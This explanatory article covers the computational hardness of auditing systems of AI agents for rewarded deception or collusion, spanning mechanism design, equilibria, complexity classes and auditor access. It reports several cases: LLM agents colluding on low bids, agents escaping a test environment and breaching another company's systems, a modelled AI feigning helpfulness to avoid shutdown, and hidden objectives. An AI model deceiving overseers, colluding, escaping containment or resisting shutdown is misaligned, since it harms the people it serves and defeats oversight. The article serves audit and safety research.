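# The computational difficulty of checking whether systems of AI agents reward deception or collusion

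## Incentives, equilibrium and computational hardness

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Mechanism design is the branch that deals with choosing the rules for such situations, such as how an auction sets its price or how a scheduler ranks jobs. Algorithmic game theory also studies how much computation it takes to find, follow or check good rules. The subject now covers software as well as people. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, lists sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads among those who already leave repeated decisions to algorithms, and AI agents can now bid, report, negotiate and set prices on such platforms too.

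An auditor of a system of AI agents may have to decide whether its rules reward lying or collusion. The auditor might work for a regulator, the platform, or a company about to connect its own agents to the system. Deception here means a report or message that the agent has reason to believe is false, and the rules reward it if it raises the agent's payoff. Collusion means coordinated play by a group of agents that benefits the group at the expense of those the system should serve. Part of the auditor's difficulty is computational, because some of the obvious checks are intractable in the worst case. Some weaker checks need little computation and still provide some guarantee.

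### Games, types and mechanisms

A game has a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how well the agent does. A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing an action, possibly with some randomness. A profile consists of one report or strategy for each agent.

In many systems, the rules also depend on information that only the agents have. For example, a scheduler that divides a cluster of processors among AI agents has to ask each agent how urgent its job is. An agent's type is what it privately knows and may misreport, such as its urgency or its cost. The mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) write $\theta_i$ for the true type of agent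 $i$, $\hat\theta_i$ for the type it reports, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the true types of the other agents. When the others report truthfully, agent $i$'s payoff is $u_i(\theta_i, \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$.

### Two auctions with the same bids

Suppose three agents want one hour on a processor, and the hour is worth 10, 7 and 4 to them. Those values are their types, and each agent starts by bidding its true value.

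In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their true values, the agent with value 10 wins the hour, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would leave the price at 7, and a bid below 7 would lose it the hour. The agent with value 7 gains nothing by bidding truthfully, but to win it would have to outbid 10 and pay 10, a loss of 3. The agent with value 4 would lose 6 by doing the same. Truthful bidding is best for each agent whether or not the others are honest, because its own bid determines only whether it wins, the other bids set the price it would pay, and a truthful bid wins exactly when that price is below the agent's value.

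In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. If the agent with value 10 bids its true value, it wins but gains nothing, whereas a bid of 7.01 would have won the hour and left it 2.99 better off. For two bidders, Balcan and colleagues write the payoff as $\mathbf{1}\{\hat\theta_1 > \theta_2\}\,(\theta_1 - \hat\theta_1)$. The first factor is 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, and the second is the agent's value minus its bid. An honest bidder therefore never earns anything, so a sensible bidder bids below its value.

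Whether shading counts as deception depends on what the rules ask for. A shaded bid misleads nobody if everyone understands bids as offers, but if the rules ask for the agent's value, it is a false report that the auction rewards. Balcan and colleagues describe most real-world auctions as first-price, and note that several large exchanges for display advertising switched to the format because ad buyers thought it more transparent. So a mechanism that fails an honesty check may still have been a reasonable choice for other reasons.

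Passing the check does not rule out rewards for collusion either, because agents who cannot gain by misreporting alone may gain by misreporting together. In the second-price auction above, the agents with values 10 and 7 could agree that the second will bid zero. The price paid to the seller then drops from 7 to 4, and the winner's gain rises from 3 to 6. The winner can pay its partner 1 and still gain 5.

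### Incentive compatibility in three strengths

A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting its type. This definition has at least three readings, which differ in what the agent knows when it decides whether to lie.

The strictest reading covers every profile. For every agent $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\hat\theta_i$ and every combination $\theta_{-i}$ of the others' types,

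$$u_i(\theta_i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(\theta_i, \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}).$$

Economists call this *ex-post* incentive compatibility. If honesty stays optimal even when the others lie, they call it *dominant-strategy* incentive compatibility, or strategy-proofness. The two coincide when the others affect an agent only through what they report, as in the auctions above. The second-price auction meets both standards.

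A weaker reading takes an average over the others' types. It needs a probability distribution $D$ from which the types come, and it supposes that the agent knows its own type but only the odds for everyone else's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\sim D|\theta_i}\big[u_i(\theta_i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}\sim D|\theta_i}\big[u_i(\theta_i, \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big] \quad\text{for all } i, \theta_i, \hat\theta_i.$$

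Incentive compatibility is usually called *ex-interim* when it requires only that no agent expects to gain by lying, averaged over what the other agents might privately know. Suppose that under some scheduler a certain lie gains an agent 5 if its rival's job is urgent and loses it 5 if not, with even odds. The lie gains nothing on average, so it does not violate the condition. But an agent that learns before reporting that its rival's job is urgent can still gain by lying, which is a concern with software agents that may share a supplier, a log or a message channel.

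The weakest reading, *ex-ante*, averages over all types, the agent's own included. Let $s$ be any plan for lying, fixed in advance, that assigns a report $s(\theta_i)$ to each true type. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[u_i(\theta_i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\big[u_i(\theta_i, s(\theta_i), \theta_{-i})\big] \quad\text{for all } i, s.$$

With no tolerance for gains from lying, the ex-ante condition is hardly weaker than the ex-interim condition, since a plan could call for lying only at the types that gain from it. The conditions differ more once the auditor tolerates small gains. A mechanism is ε-incentive compatible if no agent can gain more than ε by misreporting, which amounts to subtracting ε from the right-hand side of whichever inequality is in use. A value of ε therefore means little unless the inequality is also specified. Suppose one job in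 a thousand is of a type whose owner gains 100 by lying, and all other owners gain nothing. The average gain over all types is 0.1, so the scheduler passes the ex-ante test at ε = 0.1, but it fails the ex-interim test at any ε below 100.

### Equilibrium and regret

Many systems don't require agents to report a type. For example, sellers post prices and negotiating agents make offers, with no "true" price to compare with the posted one. The natural question for these systems is which patterns of play are stable, meaning no agent would do better by departing from them.

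In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, each with its own strategy, and no single agent gains by deviating. A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Picture a mediator who draws a whole action profile $a$ from a joint distribution $\mu$ and privately tells each agent its own part $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from the action recommended to it. Formally, for every agent $i$ and every function $\varphi$ that replaces each of its actions with some action,

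$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\varphi(a_i), a_{-i})\big].$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium has to satisfy the inequality only for constant $\varphi$, which means an agent can deviate only by playing one fixed action regardless of the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium satisfies the inequality for every $\varphi$, including constant ones, so it is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because when agents play independently, a recommendation gives an agent no information about the others' actions. The definition does not require an actual mediator, since a shared price feed or a common history of past rounds can also correlate the agents' actions.

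Hartline distinguishes Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 for each player. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player independently chooses each move with probability 1/3. They tie a third of the time and average −2 each. If a mediator instead picks with equal probability among the six profiles without a tie, both average 0 and neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. If the mediator alternates between two profiles, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, both players still average 0. A player who always played rock instead would also average 0, and one who always played paper or scissors would average −3.5 or −2.5 respectively, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player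 told to play paper can infer that the opponent has scissors and should play rock instead.

Agents that learn by repetition reach such patterns without any mediator, and regret is the quantity that connects the two. Let an agent play $a^t$ in round $t$ of $T$ rounds, and let $u^t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have paid in that round given what the others did. Its external regret is what it would have gained, on average per round, by playing the best single action in hindsight:

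$$\text{ExtReg} = \max_{a}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u^t(a) - u^t(a^t)\big].$$

Its swap regret, which some audit papers call calibrated regret, is what it would have gained by replacing each action it used with a better one:

$$\text{SwapReg} = \max_{\varphi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u^t(\varphi(a^t)) - u^t(a^t)\big].$$

In the alternating pattern of scissors and paper, each player has an external regret of 0 and a swap regret of 1, because playing rock instead of paper would turn a loss into a win in half of the rounds.

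These formulas are the equilibrium inequalities with the record of play in place of $\mu$. If every agent's external regret is zero, the empirical distribution of play (how often each action profile occurred) is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if every agent's swap regret is zero, it is a correlated equilibrium. Hartline proves both statements and their converses. Small regret gives an approximate equilibrium. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) includes a lemma that if no agent's total swap regret over $T$ rounds exceeds $R(T)$, no agent can gain more than $R(T)/T$ on average by swapping actions. These results apply to the whole record, not to the last round, and they require every agent to have low regret.

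Low regret is also easy to achieve. An agent can use a rule called exponential weights, which makes it more likely to choose actions that have had higher payoffs so far. If there are $k$ actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows what payoff each action would have given, its expected external regret stays below $2\sqrt{\ln k / T}$, or about 0.03 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds. Hartline gives a corresponding bound for swap regret of $2\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$, or about 0.1.

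### Short proofs of "yes" and of "no"

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input, $n$. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that anyone can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. A setting that does so is a certificate, and checking it takes one pass through the formula. No known proof method gives a short proof of "no" for every formula that cannot be made true.

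Checking whether a mechanism is incentive compatible for every type profile is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Golowich and Li (2022) observe in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that one type profile and one profitable misreport prove that honesty is not always optimal. The auditor runs the rules twice, once with the truth and once with the lie, and compares the results. A "yes" is a claim about all profiles, and twenty agents with ten possible types each already have $10^{20}$ of them. Without some further argument, the auditor would have to check every profile to prove that the mechanism is incentive compatible.

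PPAD is a different kind of class, made up of search problems that are known to have a solution. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, for example, so the problem is to find one. The standard PPAD problem involves an enormous collection of points joined into paths by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into any point and at most one out. Given the start of one path, another endpoint must exist, because the path has to stop somewhere. Looking at a point's neighbours is enough to check whether it is an endpoint, but finding one by following the arrows may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this one. Approximating a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them, while finding a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is in P for games given as full payoff tables and for standard families of more compactly described games, according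 to the results surveyed in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, 2026). Hartline infers that if a central computer cannot find a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time, agents who learn separately will not in general reach one quickly either. These results concern finding any equilibrium, which is easier than finding one with a given feature, such as high prices.

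Such comparisons all use reductions. A reduction quickly translates every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then yields a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Golowich and Li reduce from satisfiability to show that checking honesty is coNP-complete for mechanisms written as circuits (networks of logic gates).

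The last condition matters a great deal. If the mechanism is given as a table listing every payoff at every profile, the same paper shows that the check takes time proportional to the size of the table, which puts it in P. This is because running time is measured against the length of the input, and the table is long, often exponentially long in the number of agents. Real rules are written as programs, which are succinct representations, meaning descriptions far shorter than the full payoff table. An auditor who reads that a check is "polynomial" should ask whether that means polynomial in the size of the table or of the program.

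Hardness in this sense also concerns worst cases. If a check is coNP-complete and P differs from NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every input, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, a short argument about who sets the price settled the second-price auction for every possible profile, without trying any of them.

### What the hardness results rest on

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) dates the question to 1971 and describes a public swarm of AI agents that began working on it in November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, covers the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem and reports no solution of P versus NP. In late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was 96 per cent confident that the two classes differ. His *I’ve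 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that he went down from 97 to 95 per cent when AI models refuted a related conjecture, then up a point when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

The refuted conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how a proof from OpenAI, and then one from Anthropic, refuted it in October 2026. Earlier that month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), had refuted two other standard assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Researchers had based many hardness results on each of the three. Fischer's *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) explains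 that the reductions behind such results remain correct, but a reduction from a problem that turned out to be easier than assumed is no longer evidence of hardness.

Completeness for coNP or PPAD still holds, because it never depended on those conjectures. There is also a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the assumptions that failed. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that no comparably broad theorem supported the 3SUM assumption. Its author had believed that assumption anyway, which is some reason to be less confident in the remaining ones. In practice, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has changed little so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with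 fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The assumptions behind these hardness results differ in strength. If P ≠ NP, no fast, always-correct check exists for a coNP-complete property. Concluding that some honest mechanisms have no short proof of honesty requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP. The hardness of finding Nash equilibria requires PPAD to lie outside P, which is not known to follow from P ≠ NP. If P = NP, all three conclusions fail.

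Results that count queries need none of these assumptions. Suppose the auditor has only query access, meaning it can run the mechanism on chosen inputs but cannot see its internals. If lying benefits an agent at only one of $N$ profiles, chosen at random, an auditor who tries half of the profiles has an even chance of missing it, however fast the auditor's computer is. Anagnostides and Zheng prove an unconditional bound of this kind for correlated equilibria in which the recommendations give the agents no benefit. Finding even a rough approximation of such an equilibrium takes exponentially many payoff queries in the number of agents. Their hardness result for games with a short written description does assume that PPAD is not contained in P, because an algorithm that can read the description may find a shortcut that queries would not reveal.

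## Stating the property and what the auditor can see

The question "Does this system reward deception or collusion?" is too vague to check. Consider a scheduler that divides a cluster of processors among 20 AI agents. Each agent reports the urgency of its job as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the scheduler uses the reports to allot computing time and charge credits. A profile is one report from each agent. Since each agent has 11 possible reports, there are $11^{20}$ profiles, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. A computer that ran the scheduler on a billion profiles a second would need about 21,000 years to try them all.

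Engineers already build schedulers like this. *SAGA* (2026) describes one for AI agents. For each of a customer's unfinished tasks, it divides the processor time still needed by the time left before the deadline. It then adds up the results and gives priority to customers with higher totals. A task with one hour of work left and two hours to its deadline adds 0.5. If customers set their own deadlines and face no penalty for false ones, a customer could double that to 1 by claiming the deadline is one hour away.

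### Four questions about one scheduler

The auditor of the 20-agent scheduler might want to know whether honest reporting is optimal, whether the behaviour in the logs is stable, whether any equilibrium contains the harmful behaviour, or whether these particular agents will learn that behaviour. The scheduler can pass one of these checks and fail another.

If the scheduler is incentive compatible, honest reporting is optimal. If the auditor finds that this holds at every profile, no agent can gain by lying alone, but agents might still gain by lying together. If it fails, some agent could gain by lying at some profile, though that profile may never occur. The operator may also have accepted the failure on purpose. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) prove that when agents share resources over time, no rule that treats them anonymously can make honest reporting optimal, avoid waste,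 and prioritize repaying agents that lent resources earlier.

Stability concerns one pattern of behaviour. Suppose all 20 agents in the logs reported 10. Each could have made 10 other reports, so 200 comparisons are enough to check whether any agent would have gained by changing its report alone. If none would have, the pattern is stable, but that is not evidence of honesty. When everyone else claims 10, an agent whose true urgency is 3 may lose its place in the queue by reporting 3. If some agent would have gained, the pattern may not last, but the check doesn't show what would replace it.

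A search for harmful equilibria includes patterns of behavior that nobody has observed yet. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes whether *some* Nash equilibrium has a given property from whether *all* of them do. If some equilibrium is harmful, self-interested agents could settle into it under the system's rules, but they may settle into other behavior instead. If no equilibrium is harmful, agents that reach one will not cause that harm, but agents that never reach one still might.

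A "yes" is much easier to get when the game is repeated. Under the Nash folk theorem, which Hyland cites, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, provided players care about their long-run average payoff. Many collusive arrangements give each player at least that much, so the auditor may learn little from finding that one of them is an equilibrium.

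Whether agents learn such an arrangement depends on the agents as well as the rules. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a fixed capacity, with each agent's share proportional to its bid. For two agents that each value the whole capacity at 2, the one-round Nash equilibrium is to bid 0.5 each, which gives each a net payoff of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round converged to this equilibrium. In another prompt, which covered ten rounds, agents were told that lower bids would save everyone money and were advised to match low bids and punish high ones. In one run with that prompt, bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2 by the third round.

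Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, but the operator's takings fell from 1 to 0.3, so an auditor working for the operator might well call it collusion. The prompt nearly prescribed the strategy, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents would find it on their own. With a ten-round prompt and no hint, agents changed their bids only slowly. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total of the bids did not reach the jointly best outcome. An answer about learning therefore applies only to the models, prompts and information tested, and the auditor has to check again when any of these changes.

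### What each kind of access allows

The auditor may have a full payoff table, the source code or model weights, query access, or only logs. The auditor's access to the mechanism may differ from their access to the agents. For example, an operator might hand over the scheduler's code but be unable to share the agents' code because the agents belong to 20 different companies. The table below assumes that the auditor knows what each outcome is worth to each agent.

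| Access | Is honest reporting optimal? | Is the observed behaviour stable? | Does a harmful equilibrium exist? | Will these agents learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | Yes or no, in time proportional to the table | Yes or no, by trying each deviation | Yes or no, by checking every profile, if agents do not randomise | No answer without the agents |
| Source code or weights | One profitable lie proves "no"; proving "yes" may be infeasible | Easy with few possible reports, hard with many | Harder still in the worst case | Simulations, given the agents' weights |
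| Query access | Can find lies; a pass is partial or statistical | Can try deviations from the observed profile | Can find examples; ruling them out may take every profile | Trial runs, if the auditor can query the agents too |
| Logs alone | No general answer | Regret tests | Only if the agents have already played one | Only whether they have done so already |

Investigators of AI incidents rank access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats logs, prompts and records of tool calls as "grey-box" access, a step deeper than the inputs and outputs that an outside regulator can see. This ranking makes sense for reconstructing an incident, but for checking incentives, choosing inputs is often more useful than reading logs, because the auditor can test whether the system would reward a lie that no agent has told yet.

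Outside auditors often get less than they need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

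An auditor with query access also has to assume that the answers come from the real system. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and trained small neural networks to detect the substitution. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers (the model's intermediate computations) raised AUROC by about 0.2 on average. The target models were small classifiers, so these figures may not apply to a scheduler. An auditor with query access would still want an independent check, such as comparing answers with past logs.

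Even an auditor who knows all the rules and payoffs may be unable to tell whether a property holds if part of the outcome is hidden. In an example from Hyland, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the observer sees only the first agent's choice. The first agent always prefers 0 and the second is indifferent, so there are two equilibria that look identical to the observer, and only one has the property the observer wants to verify. If the observer sees the first agent choose 1, no equilibrium fits the observation, so the statement "every equilibrium that fits the observation has the property" is vacuously true, and a careless audit could record it as a pass. Hyland shows that deciding whether some fitting equilibrium has the property is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that contains both NP and coNP. The problem is this hard because confirming a candidate equilibrium requires ruling out every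 profitable deviation, and in these games an agent that controls 100 yes-or-no choices has $2^{100}$ strategies.

### When the payoffs are unknown

The scheduler's code determines how much computing time and how many credits each agent gets, but it doesn't specify what an hour of computing is worth to an agent. Without that value, nobody can work out whether an agent would gain by lying.

An auditor cannot determine the agents' payoffs from logs alone. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the actions of two players in equilibrium. Many payoff functions fit the same play, and a payoff of zero for every outcome fits any play, because an agent whose payoff never changes cannot gain by deviating. An agent that reports 10 every hour may have urgent jobs, be lying for profit, or be indifferent to the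 outcome. Auditors of pricing algorithms have the same problem inferring sellers' costs.

At best, the observer can recover the set of all payoffs that fit the observed behavior, and sometimes even that is impossible. An action that an agent never uses could be much worse than the ones it does use, but in an exact equilibrium, an action used even once in a billion rounds must be just as good as the others in use. The observer can't distinguish these cases from a log of realistic length. The task becomes feasible when every action in use has some known minimum probability. The number of observations needed then grows in proportion to $(n + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ the error allowed in the payoffs and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure, plus a term for detecting the rarest action.

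An auditor who can intervene learns more than one who only watches. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) analyses a moderator who recommends actions to agents and sees whether they comply. If agents sometimes switch to any action at least as good as the recommended one, the moderator can recover their payoffs up to a rescaling for each agent. If they always choose the best action, a wider range of payoffs remains possible.

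For the scheduler, the method has two drawbacks. The number of recommendations it needs grows with the number of profiles, which is $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. The rescaling also preserves the sign of the gain from a deviation but not its size, so the auditor could not tell whether a gain from lying is above or below ε. To claim ε-incentive compatibility, the auditor would need to know each agent's exchange rate between credits and computing time.

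### Whose payoff, and what counts as a report

With AI agents, it is also unclear whose payoff the auditor should use. The owner of an agent in the scheduler wants its jobs done cheaply. The developer trained the agent on a reward that may have had nothing to do with computing time. The agent's choices may fit neither the owner's goal nor that reward. Tests in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) found that agents do not reliably side with the person they represent.

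One option is to fit a payoff to the agent's behaviour and say that it acts *as if* it wanted that. Yao and colleagues do this for their bidding agents with

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}(x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ its estimate of agent $j$'s payoff, and $x_i$ its bid. The weight $\theta_i$ measures how much the agent acts as if it cared about the others' payoffs, and $\gamma_i$ how strongly it avoids bids that differ from theirs. With $\theta_i$ near 1, an agent acts to maximise the group's total. The choice of payoff can reverse the result of an audit. In a single round, jointly low bids are unstable under the owners' payoffs, since either agent would gain by bidding more, but they can be stable under the fitted ones. The fitted weights change from round to round, however, so they are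 a shaky basis for predicting how the agent would behave under different rules.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, defend modelling language-model agents as payoff maximisers because developers train them to optimise objectives. This is a better argument for using the training reward than for using the owner's payoff. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) assumes less, treating an agent's response to incentives as a measurable feature of its behaviour without claiming that the agent wants anything. The owner's payoff seems the best default for checking the rules, because owners can replace agents that earn them less. The fitted payoff is more relevant when forecasting how particular agents will behave. The auditor should specify which payoff a claim uses.

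Agents may also report in words. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) discusses mechanisms that accept unrestricted text, which a language model interprets before setting outcomes and payments. Suppose the scheduler did this, and an agent wrote that its client had a demonstration at noon. The interpreting model would now be part of the mechanism, and an agent could gain by phrasing the same urgency more persuasively, or by saying something true but misleading. The 200 comparisons that were enough to check stability would no longer suffice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens. Messages can also be a poor guide to actions. In the tests in *Colosseum* (2026), some agents planned collusion in text and then often chose non-collusive actions.

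An agent may also have an objective that neither its owner nor the auditor knows about. Goyal and colleagues recount an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Their experiments on four language models suggest that modest internal access helps detect lies. Detectors given one of a model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. However, with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no examples of it to train on, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

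### Agency loss and causal influence

Economists have long studied a *principal* who delegates work to an *agent* with better information and different aims. Rauba and colleagues apply this to systems in which one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor cannot see everything its subordinates see, because its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) is limited and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues distinguish hidden information, which economists call adverse selection, from hidden action, or moral hazard. In the scheduler, an agent that falsely reports a job as urgent exploits hidden information. An agent that obtains time for an urgent job and uses it for something else takes a hidden action. Checking whether reports are honest would not detect this.

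The quantity to measure is *agency loss*, the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it got. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner cannot see whether a worker makes an effort. The worker finds either \$500 or \$2,000 worth of ore, and effort raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The worker shirks on a fixed wage, so the owner's expected profit is \$1,000. A \$100 bonus for the larger find makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit to about \$1,433. If the worker had made the effort without a bonus, the owner's expected profit would have been \$1,500, so the bonus cuts the agency loss from \$500 to about \$67.

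An auditor can estimate agency loss without identifying any lies, but needs to know what the principal could have achieved. Rauba and colleagues define scheming as *deliberate* withholding or distortion of information. Measuring a loss does not establish scheming, because incompetence can also cause a loss.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, offer a definition that ties the harm to a particular fact. At a given equilibrium, a sender has an incentive to deceive a target about a fact if three conditions hold:

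- The target would have decided differently if the sender had played some strategy that was worse for the sender.
- The sender would lose this influence if the target could observe the fact.
- The target's decision differs from the one it would make after observing the fact.

Ward and colleagues' main example is an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. The system chooses whether to act helpfully, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 1 if its behaviour matches its type and loses 1 otherwise, and it gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if not. The human gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. In the equilibrium they examine, the system always acts helpfully and the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the system's type would shut it down half the time, so the system has an incentive to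 deceive. The human's average payoff would be 1 if the human knew the system's type, and the deception reduces it to 0.

In the scheduler, an auditor who knows the true urgencies could run the rules once on the reports and once on the true values, and see how much computing time each lie moved. To establish an *incentive* to deceive, the auditor would also need the payoffs, a causal model of who observes what, and an equilibrium to evaluate. The definition therefore also has the problem of unknown payoffs, and its result can differ between equilibria.

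The definition also covers more than false reports. Ward and colleagues describe a system rewarded for accurate predictions that gives a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. Every coordinate is correct, but this counts as deception because the operator acts differently than they would if they knew whether the diamond was in its vault. A later definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) is narrower. It requires that the sender intentionally causes the target's decision and that the target holds a false belief the sender does not share. This is closer to defining deception as a report that the agent has reason to believe is false, but the auditor then needs evidence of what the agent believes. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides some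 of this evidence by first asking a neutral question, to confirm that the agent knows the truth before it has a reason to lie.

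## Checking that honesty pays when the rules are known

An auditor who has the full payoff table can check the honesty inequality by brute force for every agent, profile and lie. A scheduler with three agents and 11 possible reports each has 1,331 profiles. At each profile, each agent could tell 10 different lies, so there are 39,930 inequalities, which a laptop can check in well under a second. The table has 43,923 entries (33 combinations of agent and true type, at 1,331 reported profiles each), so the work is roughly proportional to the table's size.

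For the 20-agent scheduler, there are $20 \times 10 \times 11^{20}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$, inequalities to check. At a billion per second, this would take more than four million years.

The auditor can also use a table as a first screen for collusion. If two agents can share their gains, the auditor checks whether any joint misreport raises their combined payoff. Three agents form three pairs, and each pair has 120 joint misreports at each profile, so the screen requires 479,160 comparisons. The second-price auction would fail this screen because its two highest bidders can gain by agreeing that one of them will bid zero.

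Symmetry can shrink the table. Golowich and Li call a rule anonymous if an agent's payoff depends on how many of the others made each report, but not on which ones did. For 20 agents with 11 reports, that leaves about 20 million combinations of the others' reports instead of $6 \times 10^{19}$. The number of inequalities falls to about $4.4 \times 10^{10}$, which would take 44 seconds to check at a billion a second. But a longer list of possible reports can still make the check too large. If urgency ran from 0 to 100, even an anonymous scheduler would need about $10^{27}$ inequalities. The auditor would also have to know that the rule is anonymous, which is itself a claim about every profile. This is sometimes clear from the code, for example when it counts the reports at each level and never reads the agents' names.

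### A lie that pays only if a formula can be true

Most schedulers are written as code rather than as a full table of outcomes. Golowich and Li model these shorter descriptions as Boolean circuits and prove that checking honesty is then coNP-complete. Their proof, which is simple enough to work through by hand, turns any logical formula into a mechanism in which an agent can gain by lying only if the formula can be true.

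Take the formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land \lnot y.$$

It requires that $x$ or $y$ is true, that $x$ is false or $z$ is true, and that $y$ is false. Three agents supply the values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ by reporting whether their jobs are urgent (true) or not (false). These three get the same payoff whatever happens, so they have no reason to lie. A fourth agent also reports "urgent" or "not urgent", and the rule decides only whether this agent gets a spare hour of computing:

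- If the fourth agent reports "urgent", it gets no hour.
- If it reports "not urgent", it gets the hour exactly when the other three reports make the formula true.

The hour is worth 1 to the fourth agent if its job is urgent and 0 if not. This is an unreasonable way to run a scheduler, but it meets the definition of a mechanism.

Suppose the fourth agent's job is urgent. An honest report always earns it 0, while a lie earns it 1 whenever the other reports satisfy the formula. The formula requires $y$ to be false, so $x$ must be true, and then $z$ must be true. Lying therefore earns more than honesty at exactly one of the eight combinations, and that combination is the short proof that the mechanism rewards lying.

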